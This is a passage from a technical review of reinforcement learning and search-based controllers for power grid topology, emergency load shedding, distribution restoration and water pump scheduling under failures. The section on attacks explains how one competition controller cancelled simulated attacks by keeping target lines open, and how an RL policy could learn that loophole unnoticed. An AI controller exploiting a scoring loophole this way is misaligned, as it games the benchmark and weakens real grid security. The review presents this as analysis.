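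Above the threshold, it evaluates a list of actions that its developers shortened in advance. One 2020 runner-up tested all of the about 65,000 actions on many simulated states and kept the 208 that came out best at least once. The 2022 winner kept 2,000.

A neural network then uses the current state to assign a probability to each action on the list, and the controller keeps the few actions with the highest probabilities. This network is usually the part trained with RL.

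Finally, the controller uses the forecast to simulate each remaining candidate for one or more steps, then carries out the one that leaves the lowest peak loading. Of the competition solutions in the survey, only the other joint winner of 2019 skipped this simulation. In the rest, the neural network narrows the list of candidates, and the final choice is based on a physical calculation. One can therefore test how much the neural network contributes by removing it and simulating every candidate on the list.

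Several competitors did more or less that, and they did well. Teams using RL took the top places in 2019. In 2020 one team won both tracks, which *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) calls robustness and adaptability. It used a policy to propose actions and a simulator to choose among them. An expert system that simulated a fixed list of 200 actions came second in the adaptability track. The 2021 runner-up simulated all 208 actions on a borrowed list and took the best. In 2022 a learned controller won and a brute-force search came second. The developers of the search had tried RL, but it didn't improve their results. The third-placed team didn't use learning either. It drew 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and at each step picked the one that reduced the peak loading most. The top two teams of 2023 used trained controllers with a conventional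 optimizer for generation.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, the 2022 winners, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, combined their learned topology agent with a redispatch optimizer. They report that the combination survived 82 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60 per cent. The comparison shows that switching is valuable, but not that a trained network has to choose the switching, because the redispatch-only baseline had no topology actions.

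Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested how switching plans perform when the forecast is wrong. They planned for one set of conditions and then changed the wind output, either by 10 per cent everywhere or by 25 per cent in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made congestion much worse, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. A simulation check can't catch these cases if it uses the same wrong forecast.

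Adversarial training was an early attempt to prepare policies specifically for failures. Developers let an opponent disconnect lines during training, so that a policy that leaves the grid fragile collects less reward. Omnes, Marot and Donnot applied the idea to L2RPN-style control in 2021. The 2023 winners used a related method to shorten their action list. They searched separately for the best responses to ordinary overloads, responses to an attack that had just happened, and actions that would soften a future attack. The weakness of all such training is that it prepares the policy for the particular opponent used. If that opponent attacks only a fixed list of lines, good results may be weak evidence of how the policy would handle the loss of any other line.

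### A top 2026 entry without a learned rule

The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in 2026 keeps the four-stage outline but replaces the neural network with more simulation. When the grid comes under stress, the controller gathers candidate actions from a library of 907 substation configurations prepared in advance and generates further configurations near the overloaded lines. It also considers up to three line openings and various changes to generators and batteries, with two optimizers proposing some of the generator changes. It simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead and scores it on congestion, wasted renewable energy and redispatch cost. It takes the best one, then tries adding the best actions from the other regions, and keeps each addition only if the combined score improves.

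A separate routine handles planned outages. Up to an hour before a line is due to leave service, the controller simulates its removal. If the result looks dangerous, the controller switches the grid into a configuration that survived the same outage in past scenarios, if it has one on record. The developers found that choosing a configuration by a short forecast worked less well here, because the forecast ended too early to show whether an overload would clear.

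The controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test and scored 64.39. In the earlier validation phase it completed fewer scenarios (184 of 208) but scored higher (72.93), and its developers have not worked out why. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds.

To find out which parts mattered, the developers removed them one at a time and reran 764 scenarios on their own machines.

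| Version | Scenarios completed, of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without OptimCVXPY, an existing optimizer for generation and storage | 631 |
| Without opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 |
| Without its own generation optimizer | 682 |
| Without a 40-minute survival check | 688 |
| Without preparing for planned outages | 689 |
| Without configurations generated on the spot | 689 |
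| Without keeping room to lower generation | 697 |
| Without limits for planned outages in its own optimizer | 700 |
| Without line openings chosen by outage factors | 702 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 |

The differences for the last three components removed are small enough to be due to chance. On its own, OptimCVXPY did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it moved the generators into positions from which no feasible adjustment remained. Yet it was the most valuable part of the full controller, which carries out OptimCVXPY's proposals only after a simulation confirms that they help.

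The developers tried machine learning in three parts of the system. A network that proposed extra candidates did not detectably improve the score. The best learned ranking only equalled the hand-written one. A policy that chose actions directly, without the simulation comparison, performed worse after training than before. The developers also trained models to predict which candidates would still survive a failure 40 to 200 steps later. Given one candidate that survived and one that didn't, the models ranked the pair correctly 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

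That is fairly discouraging for learning, but as the developers acknowledge, it is one team's experience with its own models. The leaderboard doesn't settle the question either, because their paper doesn't describe how the other four top entries worked, and some may well have been trained. The paper gives only those entries' total computing times in the validation phase, which ranged from 6,744 to 57,763 seconds, compared with 17,384 for the developers' own entry.

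### How keeping lines open cancelled attacks

The second row of removals in the table, opening lines to prevent attacks, depends on a quirk of the benchmark. When an attack is due in a region, the simulator cancels it if any line on that region's target list is out of service. The simulator also doesn't restart the countdown, so it cancels later scheduled attacks too, until none are left.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues picked one target line in each of three regions, choosing lines whose absence did little harm on average. Their controller opened all three lines whenever the peak loading was no higher than 95 per cent, without simulating the consequences first. Only 62 attacks went ahead over the 764 scenarios. Without these openings, 2,378 attacks went ahead and the controller completed 27 fewer scenarios.

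The controller still completed 679 scenarios with many more attacks, but the developers had switched off only one of the two rules that could block attacks. The other rule still stopped the controller from reconnecting a region's only missing target line unless loadings were high. The 2,378 attacks come to about three per scenario, or one per region per week, whereas a 32-hour schedule would produce about five per region. The first attack in a region probably took out a line, the controller left it out, and the missing line blocked later attacks. If so, the experiment never tested the controller against anything like the full schedule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues themselves warn that the attack counts measure exposure, not the ability to withstand an attack.

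The trick would be harmful on a real grid, because a storm can hit a region that already has a line out, and opening three lines uses up the redundancy that the N-1 rule exists to protect. In the simulator, a policy that only reconnects lines completed 92 scenarios, compared with 152 for doing nothing, because each reconnection exposed the region to attack again. Reconnecting a line can also be unsafe on a real grid, as voltages in Spain showed, but here it was harmful for a reason that exists only in the simulator.

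The organizers added the opponent to encourage secure operation, but in this edition a controller could gain by running a weaker grid. Completion rates from this edition therefore can't be used as a measure of N-1 security. People found this loophole by reading the rules, and they published it in full. An RL policy could learn to exploit it by trial and error, because scenarios with a line missing earned more reward, and its developers might not notice. An opponent that chose another target when one line was out would close the loophole. Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest going further, with attackers that adapt their timing and targets to do the most damage.

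### Tree search and learned risk estimates

Two other studies from 2026 give learning a larger role, on different grids and with different measures of success.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted AlphaZero, a method originally developed for board games. Their controller plans with a tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and spends more effort on the promising ones. At each point it tries the action a with the highest value of

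Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average reward from earlier simulations that took action a, N is the number of simulations so far at that point, and N(a) is the number of those that took a. P(a) is a neural network's initial estimate of how good a is, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards actions that the network rates highly and few simulations have taken so far.

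On a grid with 14 substations, this controller survived for an average of 98.43 per cent of a four-week horizon. The best controller trained with PPO, a widely used RL method without such planning, reached 91.80 per cent. These figures are shares of time survived, so they can't be compared with the 189 of 208 completed scenarios in AI4RealNet. The test was also much easier, because the grid is small and Zetto and colleagues describe no opponent that attacks lines.

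They then removed the network's guidance from the search. With guidance, and with a simple forward calculation to judge each new position, the controller survived an average of 7,250 out of 8,064 steps. Without guidance, it survived 7,220 and needed less training. A version that relied on learned values performed comparably but was so slow that it never finished its planned training. The unguided version still trained a network on the choices that the search made, but the search hardly benefited from what the network had learned. Zetto and colleagues conclude that grid control may depend more on search and physical rules of thumb than on the learned policy. Their evidence supports that for a 14-substation grid with 203 actions, but a larger grid has far more options to search, and guidance might help more there.

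Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, did test a larger one. They trained a network to predict the peak line loading after each possible action. When the grid is in danger, the controller keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predicted loading from a library of 73,357. A second network, trained with PPO, scores the actions, and the controller subtracts a penalty for predicted risk from each score. The risk estimate reflects grid physics through the simulated examples used in training, so it is fast but isn't guaranteed to be right for an outage those examples didn't include.

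Dogoulis and Cordy's hardest test was a 118-substation grid with planned maintenance and an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at once. Their controller kept the grid running for an average of 435 steps, about a day and a half, out of the week-long test's 2,017. PPO without the risk estimate lasted 113 steps, and a switching-only version of the 2023 competition winner, a heavily engineered controller, lasted 718. The learned risk estimate helped a great deal, but none of the three controllers came close to lasting the full week on average. The test used only five scenarios, and Dogoulis and Cordy limited their controller to one action per step where the rules allowed several, which may explain part of the gap.

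They stress that their controller is about two and a half times as fast as the 2023 one, taking 32 milliseconds per step instead of 81. As with the Jiangsu prototype, the extra speed adds little on a five-minute cycle unless the controller uses the time saved to simulate more of its candidates.

Results like these are hard to compare because each team picks its own action list, inputs and grid. Marchesini and colleagues built RL2Grid to fix that. Working with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany, they defined 39 standard tasks on seven base grids, most of them with unexpected outages as well as maintenance. The topology tasks have several difficulty levels, and harder levels have longer lists of actions. To build the lists, they spent 72 hours on a computer cluster ranking sampled actions by how long the grid survived after each. The reward is the same for every controller and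 combines survival, line loadings and cost. Some versions of the tasks define safety limits separately from the reward, so developers can see directly whether a policy broke one.

Marchesini and colleagues also added two simple operator practices to the training of each RL method: take no action while the grid is safe, and restore the topology after changing it. Every method performed far better with them. Hand-written rules like these are common in L2RPN entries, so some of the apparent success of trained policies may come from the rules.

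### What learning adds to search

The case for learning is weak on a 118-bus grid with a decision every five minutes, because there is time to simulate hundreds of candidates. The 2026 entry shows how much this can achieve. But a national grid has thousands of buses, and simulation gets slower as the grid grows. Krame Kadurha and colleagues estimate that the time for a decision rises with the number of candidates, the number of steps simulated, and the number of buses to the power of 1.5. With the same number of candidates, going from 118 to 6,000 buses would multiply the time by about 360, so a decision that took 0.77 seconds would take more than four and a half minutes, nearly the whole interval. Simulating many candidates in parallel would bring the time back down, as would a good learned ranking that left fewer candidates to simulate.

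The simulation check will usually expose a harmful action that the network ranks highly, but it can't test an action that the network has discarded, even if only that action would have saved the grid. The network is most likely to make this mistake after an unusual outage, when the grid's state least resembles the training examples. Lists prepared by search have the same weakness in a milder form. The 2026 controller completed 17 more scenarios when it could add configurations generated on the spot to its prepared library, which suggests that the library missed some useful actions. A cautious design would let a network rank the candidates but reserve some simulation time for actions it had rejected.

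Developers have started to bring the N-1 rule into training. At a conference in September, Jendrian (2026) presented RL agents that propose switching immediately after a contingency, as decision support for control rooms. The agents train inside the same kind of contingency analysis that operators use, which addresses a gap in the original L2RPN rules. The published description covers the design and a live demonstration but does not compare the agents with search. RL2Grid's shared tasks would allow a fair comparison, in which a trained ranking and a plain search get the same action list, simulator and computing time, and are tested on outages new to both.

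## Emergency action and restoration after a fault

The competition controllers make a decision every five minutes, which is too slow when voltage can collapse in ten seconds. Utilities leave such emergencies to relays that shed load, disconnecting customers by a fixed rule. After damage cuts power to part of a local network, the utility must also work out which customers the surviving lines can still reach. Researchers have trained controllers for both tasks, largely because a trained policy responds quickly. Load shedding needs that speed, but it is a fairly weak reason to use a trained policy for restoration.

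### Relays that shed load by rule

An under-frequency relay disconnects a block of customers when frequency falls below a set value. In continental Europe, relays disconnect the first block at 49 Hz and more blocks if frequency keeps falling. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid, so the relays react to the same signal without communicating.

Voltage varies from place to place, so it matters much more where the load comes off. Under-voltage relays follow a rule of the form "if voltage stays below this level for this long, disconnect this much". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, used three stages as their example of industry practice:

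| Voltage below (share of normal) | For at least | Share of original load disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.33 s | 20% |
| 80% | 0.5 s | 20% |
| 90% | 1.5 s | 20% |

Researchers wanted to improve on load-shedding relays in one emergency, when voltage stays low after a short circuit. The short circuit pulls voltage down for a fraction of a second, and nearby air-conditioner motors stall. The stalled motors draw heavy current, which holds voltage down for several seconds after the short circuit has gone. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that several US utilities have seen this happen. Disconnecting some load lets the voltage recover.

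Relays shed load quickly and without any communication link, but each one measures only its own substation. Engineers choose the settings from studies done in advance and tend to be cautious. As a result, according to Huang and colleagues, relays often shed more load than necessary.

### Training a controller to shed less

Huang and colleagues worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, and at Google. Their method became the core of HADREC, a federally funded project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Its partners included the utility PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy.

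On a test grid with 300 buses, their controller receives 154 voltages and the share of load still connected at 46 buses. At each step it can disconnect up to 20 per cent of the original load at each of those 46. The reward is

r = c₁ Σ ΔV − c₂ Σ ΔP − c₃ u

ΔV is zero at a bus whose voltage recovers on schedule and negative otherwise. The schedule comes from a utility's planning standard, which requires voltage to return to 80 per cent of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90 per cent within 0.5 and 95 per cent within 1.5. ΔP is the load shed, u is a penalty for pointless actions such as shedding load that is already off, and the constants c weight the terms. If any bus is still below 95 per cent four seconds after the fault clears, the reward becomes −10,000.

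This formula doesn't account for high voltage, since ΔV is zero whether a bus is at 100 or 120 per cent of normal. In Iberia, load shedding was among the causes of the final rise in voltage. With this reward, only the penalty for shedding load would discourage a policy from contributing to such a rise.

The training method is a form of random search. The program takes the policy's weights θ, nudges them in a random direction δ and then in the opposite direction, and simulates a set of faults with each version. It repeats this for many directions, keeps the b directions that produced the highest rewards, and updates the weights:

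new θ = old θ + (α / bσ) Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

Here r₊ and r₋ are the average rewards from the two nudges, α is the step size and σ is the spread of the rewards. The simulations are independent, so hundreds of processors can run them in parallel. On the 300-bus grid, this cut training time from about 40 days to less than ten hours.

*Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (Qiuhua Huang, 2023) gives the team's later results on a much larger synthetic model of the Texas grid. In the table, "better" means a higher total reward than with the relays.

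| Test grid | Training cases | Test cases | Better than relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 9 | 120 | Every case that needed shedding |
| 300 buses | 27 | 170 | 98.8% |
| Synthetic Texas | 14,000 | 56,000 | 99.7% |

In the larger Texas test, the controller shed 26 per cent less load than the relays on average. This is near the bottom of the range in an early announcement from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2019), which gave 20 to 65 per cent fewer affected customers, although load and customers are not quite the same measure.

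### Faults the controller had not met in training

Most of the test faults were new to the controller, so it did generalize beyond its training to a real degree. On the 300-bus grid, it trained on short circuits at nine buses and was tested on them at 34, with some lasting longer than any in training. The Texas tests doubled the number of fault locations and included faults of up to 0.4 seconds, whereas every training fault had lasted 0.1 seconds. In the remaining 0.3 per cent of Texas cases, roughly 170, the controller did no better than the relays, and Huang's slides do not describe what went wrong.

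The tests provide less evidence about how the controller performs when equipment is missing. In the 39-bus study, every short circuit cleared itself, so all the lines were still in service afterwards. On a real grid, a relay usually clears a fault by opening the line, and the controller then has to operate the network without that line.

The comparison may also favour the controller, because the relays' highest threshold is 90 per cent and the standard requires 95. A bus stuck at 92 per cent would never trigger a relay, yet it would incur the −10,000 penalty. In more than half of the 300-bus tests, the relays scored over 10,000 points worse than the controller, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a failure to restore voltage. In some of those tests, buses could have settled just below 95 per cent, and a fourth relay stage might have fixed this. Relays tuned for the same standard would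 have been a fairer baseline.

The other baseline, model-predictive control, did about as well as the trained policy but needed an average of 63 seconds of computing, compared with 0.72 seconds for the policy. The trained policy has a clear advantage here because voltage emergencies of this kind last only 5 to 30 seconds, so model-predictive control produces its answer too late.

HADREC also tried to handle grid conditions that differ from those in training. One version gives the policy a short list of extra numbers that describe the current state of the grid. When conditions change, the program searches for better values of these numbers without changing the policy's weights. The search takes 5.3 minutes, which is fast enough to prepare for an approaching storm but too slow for a sequence like the Czech one.

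Another version switches between the learned policy and a rule-based one, using whichever looks more reliable in the circumstances. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), the project's final report, states that this hybrid met its targets on the Texas grid in tests that included 20 extreme faults. The team later tested it on a real system with 20,000 buses, but the report does not give the outcome. The hybrid is probably the most relevant part of the project for a utility worried about unfamiliar failures, but the report has no figures on how often it switched or whether it did so in time.

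The best-known HADREC result comes from a single simulated case built on grid states recorded in PacifiCorp's data. After a severe disturbance, conventional relays would have disconnected eight generators that were falling out of step with the grid, about 1,000 MW in all. The learned controller disconnected one 300 MW generator and responded about 20 per cent faster.

PNNL released the code but listed no follow-on funding when the project closed. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning*, a 2023 review by relay engineers, classifies wide-area control with reinforcement learning as an "emerging" application rather than an existing one.

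### Reconnecting a damaged distribution network

Most distribution networks are shaped like a tree, with power flowing outward from one substation. Normally closed sectionalizing switches divide the branches into sections, and normally open tie switches can connect neighbouring branches. When a single section fails, rule-based fault isolation closes a tie switch to feed the customers beyond it.

The rule fails when the neighbouring feeder lacks spare capacity or is also damaged. Suppose the customers beyond the fault need 2 MW and the neighbouring feeder can spare only 1.5 MW. The program must either leave the tie open or first disconnect 0.5 MW of load, preferably without cutting off critical customers such as hospitals. If a storm has also cut the neighbouring feeder, the program needs another route.

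When no route to the substation remains, a local generator may be able to supply the disconnected area, called an island. The generator must be grid-forming, meaning that it sets its own voltage and frequency. Most solar panels are grid-feeding generators, which can only follow an existing voltage, so a street with many panels can remain without power even when the sun is shining.

With several faults, the choice of switches, islands and loads becomes a large combinatorial problem. The usual method is mixed-integer optimization, where "integer" refers to the yes-or-no decisions. In the version that Jacob, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time outage management in active distribution networks using reinforcement learning over graphs*, used for comparison, the solver maximizes the total load served, Σ δᵢPᵢ, where Pᵢ is the demand of load i and δᵢ is 1 if it stays connected and 0 if not.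 Each switch has a similar variable s, and the flow through it must satisfy

−F·s ≤ flow ≤ F·s

where F is the line's limit. An open switch (s = 0) therefore carries nothing. Flow on a damaged line is fixed at zero, and further equations keep voltages in range.

In March 2026, most of the same team published a newer learned alternative in *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (Jacob, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). They used a standard 123-bus test feeder with 13 sectionalizing switches, 9 ties, 7 grid-forming generators and 6 grid-feeding generators added. The 22 switches alone allow about four million combinations. The policy is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points of the network, so conditions several buses away can affect the decision at one switch. The new feature also links points whose surroundings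 have a similar shape, even when they are far apart.

Training used 10,000 generated outages. Each was created by choosing a centre from 25 locations, drawing a circle of random size around it and disconnecting up to 30 per cent of the lines inside, roughly as a local storm might. The reward is the share of demand served minus a voltage penalty, or −1 if the simulator finds no valid solution.

On three sets of 100 new outages, the policy served an average of 68 to 73 per cent of demand, compared with 64 to 69 per cent for an otherwise similar policy without the new feature. It earned a higher reward in 82 to 87 of every 100 outages, but took up to 240 hours to train, compared with 48 for the other policy.

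Jacob and colleagues also report 6 to 8 per cent fewer voltage violations, but this may be partly the same result counted twice. The average violation across the whole network was about 0.2, or 20 per cent of normal voltage, which is too high for a working feeder. The most likely explanation is that disconnected points count as zero volts, in which case serving more customers automatically lowers the average.

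Each learned policy was compared only with the other. Between a quarter and a third of demand went unserved, and it is impossible to tell how much of that was unavoidable without an optimizer's solution for the same outages. The test sets also excluded outages for which the simulator found no valid state, and these may well include some of the worst.

Other designs divide restoration among several controllers, which makes sense when the grid is already split into sections. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) gives a separate controller to each microgrid, a section that can run disconnected from the rest of the grid. During training, a shared neural network scores the controllers' joint performance.

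### What a faster answer is worth

The 2024 study compares a learned policy with an optimizer on three feeders, with two outages each. On the 123-bus feeder, the policy took about 0.009 seconds and the optimizer took 0.91 seconds. The policy served nearly as much energy as the optimizer.

Jacob and colleagues present the hundredfold difference as a gain in resilience. On the smallest feeder, they report that waiting for the optimizer left 607 kilowatt-seconds (0.17 kilowatt-hours) of energy unserved. A kettle uses about that much in five minutes. The feeder's total load is 3.5 MW, so if the learned plan served 1 per cent less of it than the optimal plan, the optimal plan would make up the lost energy in 17 seconds and keep serving more load for the rest of the outage.

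The delay also left voltage too low for tens of cycles, less than about a second, and Jacob and colleagues argue that this raises the risk of further failures. But their comparison starts after other equipment has detected, located and isolated the fault. On a real feeder, those steps and moving the switches would usually take longer than the optimizer's 0.91 seconds.

Larger networks could change this, because solving time can grow steeply with the number of switches. A utility with hundreds of switches might wait minutes for the best solution. These tests show little sign of steep growth yet, since the optimizer took about 0.3 seconds on a 13-bus network and three times as long on a 123-bus network.

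### What the restoration studies leave out

Neither study by Jacob and colleagues compares its policy with rule-based fault isolation. For a single fault with a healthy neighbour, the two methods may well give the same answer. A useful test would record how often they differ and which is right when they do.

The simulation also omits relays. Protection on a distribution feeder is generally designed for a tree-shaped network, with fault current arriving from one direction, but the 2026 policy can close loops. Its developers report that penalizing loops made training worse, that good solutions tended to be trees anyway, and that emergency operation need not follow the normal assumptions. Even if they are right, a loop or a small island can leave relays unable to detect the next fault, and the simulation would not show this.

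Both studies handle a failed switch with a mask, which sets the probability of closing it to zero. The 2024 study also tested a simpler neural network, which in three of the six outages tried to close a switch on a line that was out. The graph-based policy made no such error. However, a mask only works for failures the control room knows about, and it treats the switch as open, so it doesn't cover a switch that has jammed closed or reports the wrong position. The 2024 paper also leaves failed communications for later work.

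When power returns after an outage of several hours, refrigerators and heaters all start at once, causing a surge in demand called cold-load pickup. The 2024 study, however, draws its training loads from an ordinary annual profile. In its simulation, a 250 kW generator could supply an island whose customers normally use 240 kW. If demand returned at one and a half times its normal level, it would reach 360 kW and the island would collapse. Utilities avoid this by reconnecting customers in stages, with extra care for large motors such as water pumps. A policy that picks only a final arrangement of switches does not plan those stages.

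The rewards also treat every kilowatt alike, so a hospital counts for no more than an empty office using the same power. Weighting loads by importance would easily fix this. Crew safety is harder to include because the simulator doesn't model people. A repair worker may be on a line that is electrically sound, and the policy would take this into account only if someone entered the work permit as another mask.

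### Whether speed justifies closed loop

Advisory mode barely makes sense in a voltage emergency, because nobody can read, judge and approve a plan for 46 substations in the eight seconds the event lasts. Huang and colleagues suggest, however, that their controller's speed leaves operators time to verify its actions. PNNL also tended to describe HADREC as decision support, and Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) placed it among virtual assistants for operators in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a report from the same laboratory. They wanted users to be able to take manual control if a tool malfunctions. With HADREC's load shedding, a person could do that only before or after the event.

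But load shedding is already closed loop, since the relays act without an operator. The utility's choice is whether to replace one automatic device with another that is more economical but harder to check. The new device also depends on links to a control centre, which the relays don't need. Keeping the relays as a fallback is the obvious precaution, and PSRC lists redundancy in case of failure among its criteria for accepting such software. But if the relays keep their present settings, they may shed load that the learned controller would have left connected, which would undo much of the saving. Making them slower or less sensitive would weaken the backup if the controller fails. The published tests compare the controller with relays but do not run the two together.

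A utility could give up some of the speed and use the learned controller less ambitiously, running it in simulation every few minutes to suggest better relay settings for the current conditions. An engineer would approve the settings before any fault occurred, and the relays would still act on their own. This would capture only part of the 26 per cent, but people would have minutes to review each proposal.

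The argument for closed-loop restoration mostly supports conventional automation. A rule that engineers can test exhaustively suits simple faults, and in the published cases an optimizer handles complicated ones in under a second. If a person takes two minutes to check the plan, customers drawing 1 MW go without about 33 kilowatt-hours, but the operator has time to telephone the crew and ask whether anyone is still working on the line.

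## Pump and valve control in water networks when equipment fails

Tanks keep supplying water for a while after a pumping station fails. How long they last depends mainly on how full they were when the pumps stopped, which the pump scheduler largely determines.

Researchers have mostly tested learned pump and valve controllers with all the equipment working. A few tests include burst pipes, and even fewer include a failed pump or a power cut. Many conclusions about failures therefore come from arithmetic and from simulations of networks with ordinary, rule-based control.

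### What a pump schedule has to balance

Pumping takes up to 80 per cent of the energy that municipal water systems use, according to Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*. A scheduler that uses the tariff and a demand forecast to shift pumping to cheap hours also has to keep every tank between its minimum and maximum levels, and the pressure at every customer within limits. It should not start and stop pumps too often, which wears them out. It also has to let the tanks partly drain and refill, because water that stands too long loses quality.

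The level in a tank follows from a simple balance:

A · dh/dt = inflow − demand

where A is the tank's floor area, h is the water level and dh/dt is the rate at which the level changes. A typical reward for one time step is

r = −(price × energy) − λ₁ × (metres outside the level limits) − λ₂ × (pump starts) − λ₃ × (excess water age)

where each λ is again a weight.

In *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022) published a simulator of a working facility and three years of minute-by-minute records of how its staff ran it. Four pumps of different sizes feed two tanks on higher ground, which together hold 16,000 m³ when the water is 10 m deep. The staff fill the tanks before the daily peak in consumption, let the level fall afterwards, and generally use each pump no more than once a day. They keep at least 3 m of water in the tanks, roughly 4,800 m³, as a reserve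 for unexpected events.

The reward in the testbed reflects these habits. The controller can let the level fall below the 3 m reserve, but it loses up to 10 points as the level drops from 3 m to 2 m. It gains 10 points the first time each day that the level drops below 6 m, so that old water leaves the tanks. Donâncio and colleagues report that in earlier work, policies trained on a large set of such records could outperform the staff. But a policy can learn about failures from such records only if some happened during those three years.

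### A tank that is low when the power fails

Some simpler training problems neither require nor reward keeping water in reserve in case a pump fails. MathWorks' *Water Distribution System Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning*, a software tutorial, treats demand as met as long as the water level in its 7 m deep tank stays above zero. The water task in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of RL benchmarks, scores a controller on the share of demand it meets and on the risk of overflow.

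The tutorial's tank holds 280 m³ when full. If customers draw a steady 50 m³ an hour and electricity is expensive from 16:00 to 20:00, the cheapest schedule fills the tank to 7 m by 16:00 and then switches the pumps off. Over the next four hours customers draw 200 m³, which lowers the level by 200/40 = 5 m, to 2 m. If the power fails at 20:00, just before pumping resumes, the remaining 80 m³ will last 1.6 hours.

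| Level when pumping stops | Water left | Lasts at 50 m³ per hour | Lasts if a fire hydrant draws another 60 m³ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 280 m³ | 5.6 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 4 m | 160 m³ | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 m | 80 m³ | 1.6 hours | 0.7 hours |

If the utility requires at least 4 m at all times, the tank can give up only 120 m³ in the expensive period, and it reaches that limit at 18:24. A pump that delivers 100 m³ an hour then has to run for 48 minutes at the high price. This raises the water level to 5 m by 19:12, and the level falls back to 4 m by 20:00. A power cut at the worst moment would leave 3.2 hours of water, twice as much as before.

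The larger reserve moves 80 m³ of pumping from cheap hours to expensive ones. A pump that is 70 per cent efficient uses about 0.2 kWh to lift a cubic metre of water by 50 m. If the two prices differ by €0.20 per kWh, the larger reserve costs about €3 a day.

A real tank would probably run out sooner, since evening demand is usually above average and customers on high ground lose pressure before the tank is empty. The length of the training runs also affects the policy. If each run ends at midnight and leftover water adds nothing to the reward, the best policy finishes the day with the tank as low as the rules allow. Donâncio and colleagues start each simulated day at the level where the previous one ended, so a policy that drains the tanks at least has to start the next day with them low.

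Yang and colleagues protect the reserve by comparing the learned controller with a trusted one, such as the level-keeping rule that a building already uses. The learned controller may take any action for which

R(learned) ≤ (1 + λ) × R(trusted)

still holds at every step. R is a running total of risk, which grows when the tank is far from its normal level or the pumps draw a lot of power, and λ is the extra risk that the owner accepts. Yang and colleagues prove that their method satisfies this condition whatever the demand, and on a model of a building's water supply it reduced costs and carbon emissions. They had in mind places like a conference centre, which needs a full tank if there is a fire or the city's mains fail.

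However, the condition limits a total and sets no minimum tank level, so a controller that has stayed close to normal all day may still be able to let the level drop sharply once in the evening. The proof's tank equation also assumes that a pump delivers whatever the controller commands.

*A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler that accounts for uncertainty without a trained policy. At each step, it solves an optimization problem that leaves a margin for errors in the demand forecast and the model, up to bounds taken from simulations and demand data. On a model of the network in Randers, a medium-sized Danish town, it kept within limits better than ordinary predictive control, at a comparable cost. Losing a pump causes a far larger error than a wrong forecast, so the margin would cover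 a pump failure only if the utility widened the bounds to include it.

### Learned pump control with everything working

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth, 2020), an early study that later ones often cite, trained a pump controller on two benchmark networks, Anytown with 22 nodes and D-Town with 399. The controller reads the pressure at every node and raises or lowers one pump speed at a time until it settles on a set of speeds. Half of its score depended on how many nodes had acceptable pressure, and the rest on pump efficiency and on supplying customers from the pumps instead of the tanks. It reached more than 98 per cent of the best conventional optimizer's score in about half the time.

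Each test covered a single moment with randomly drawn demand, so it included no tariff and no tank could run dry. The scoring also penalized drawing water from the tanks, which Hajgató and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Later studies added tariffs and tank levels that change over time.

*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used a real utility's data from 2019 to 2023. The network has six pump and valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. Autodesk Research's *Revolutionizing Water Management* labels the network as Anglian's. The controller's reward weighted keeping tank levels within limits at 0.7 and energy cost at 0.3. In 330 simulated days, the controller broke the limits 87 per cent less often than the utility had and cut energy cost by 0.2 per cent. A version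 trained only to respect the limits broke them 93 per cent less often but cost 1.1 per cent more.

The controller kept the tanks within limits better than the utility did, but it saved hardly any money. The improvement is uncertain because the utility's violations happened in the real network, while the controller's happened in a simulator whose errors build up over the day. Patel and colleagues also don't separate the days when a pump was broken and the operators had little choice.

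The researchers did not fully trust the simulator, so they built a hybrid controller. It searches past records for the closest match to current conditions and proposes what the operators did then. If the simulator predicts that this will break a limit, the learned controller takes over for that period. In the best-balanced version, the takeover reduced violations by 23 per cent while it lasted and by 15 per cent afterwards. The search compares factors such as tank levels and forecast demand. Unless it also compares which pumps are available, the closest match after a failure may be a day when the utility relied on the broken pump.

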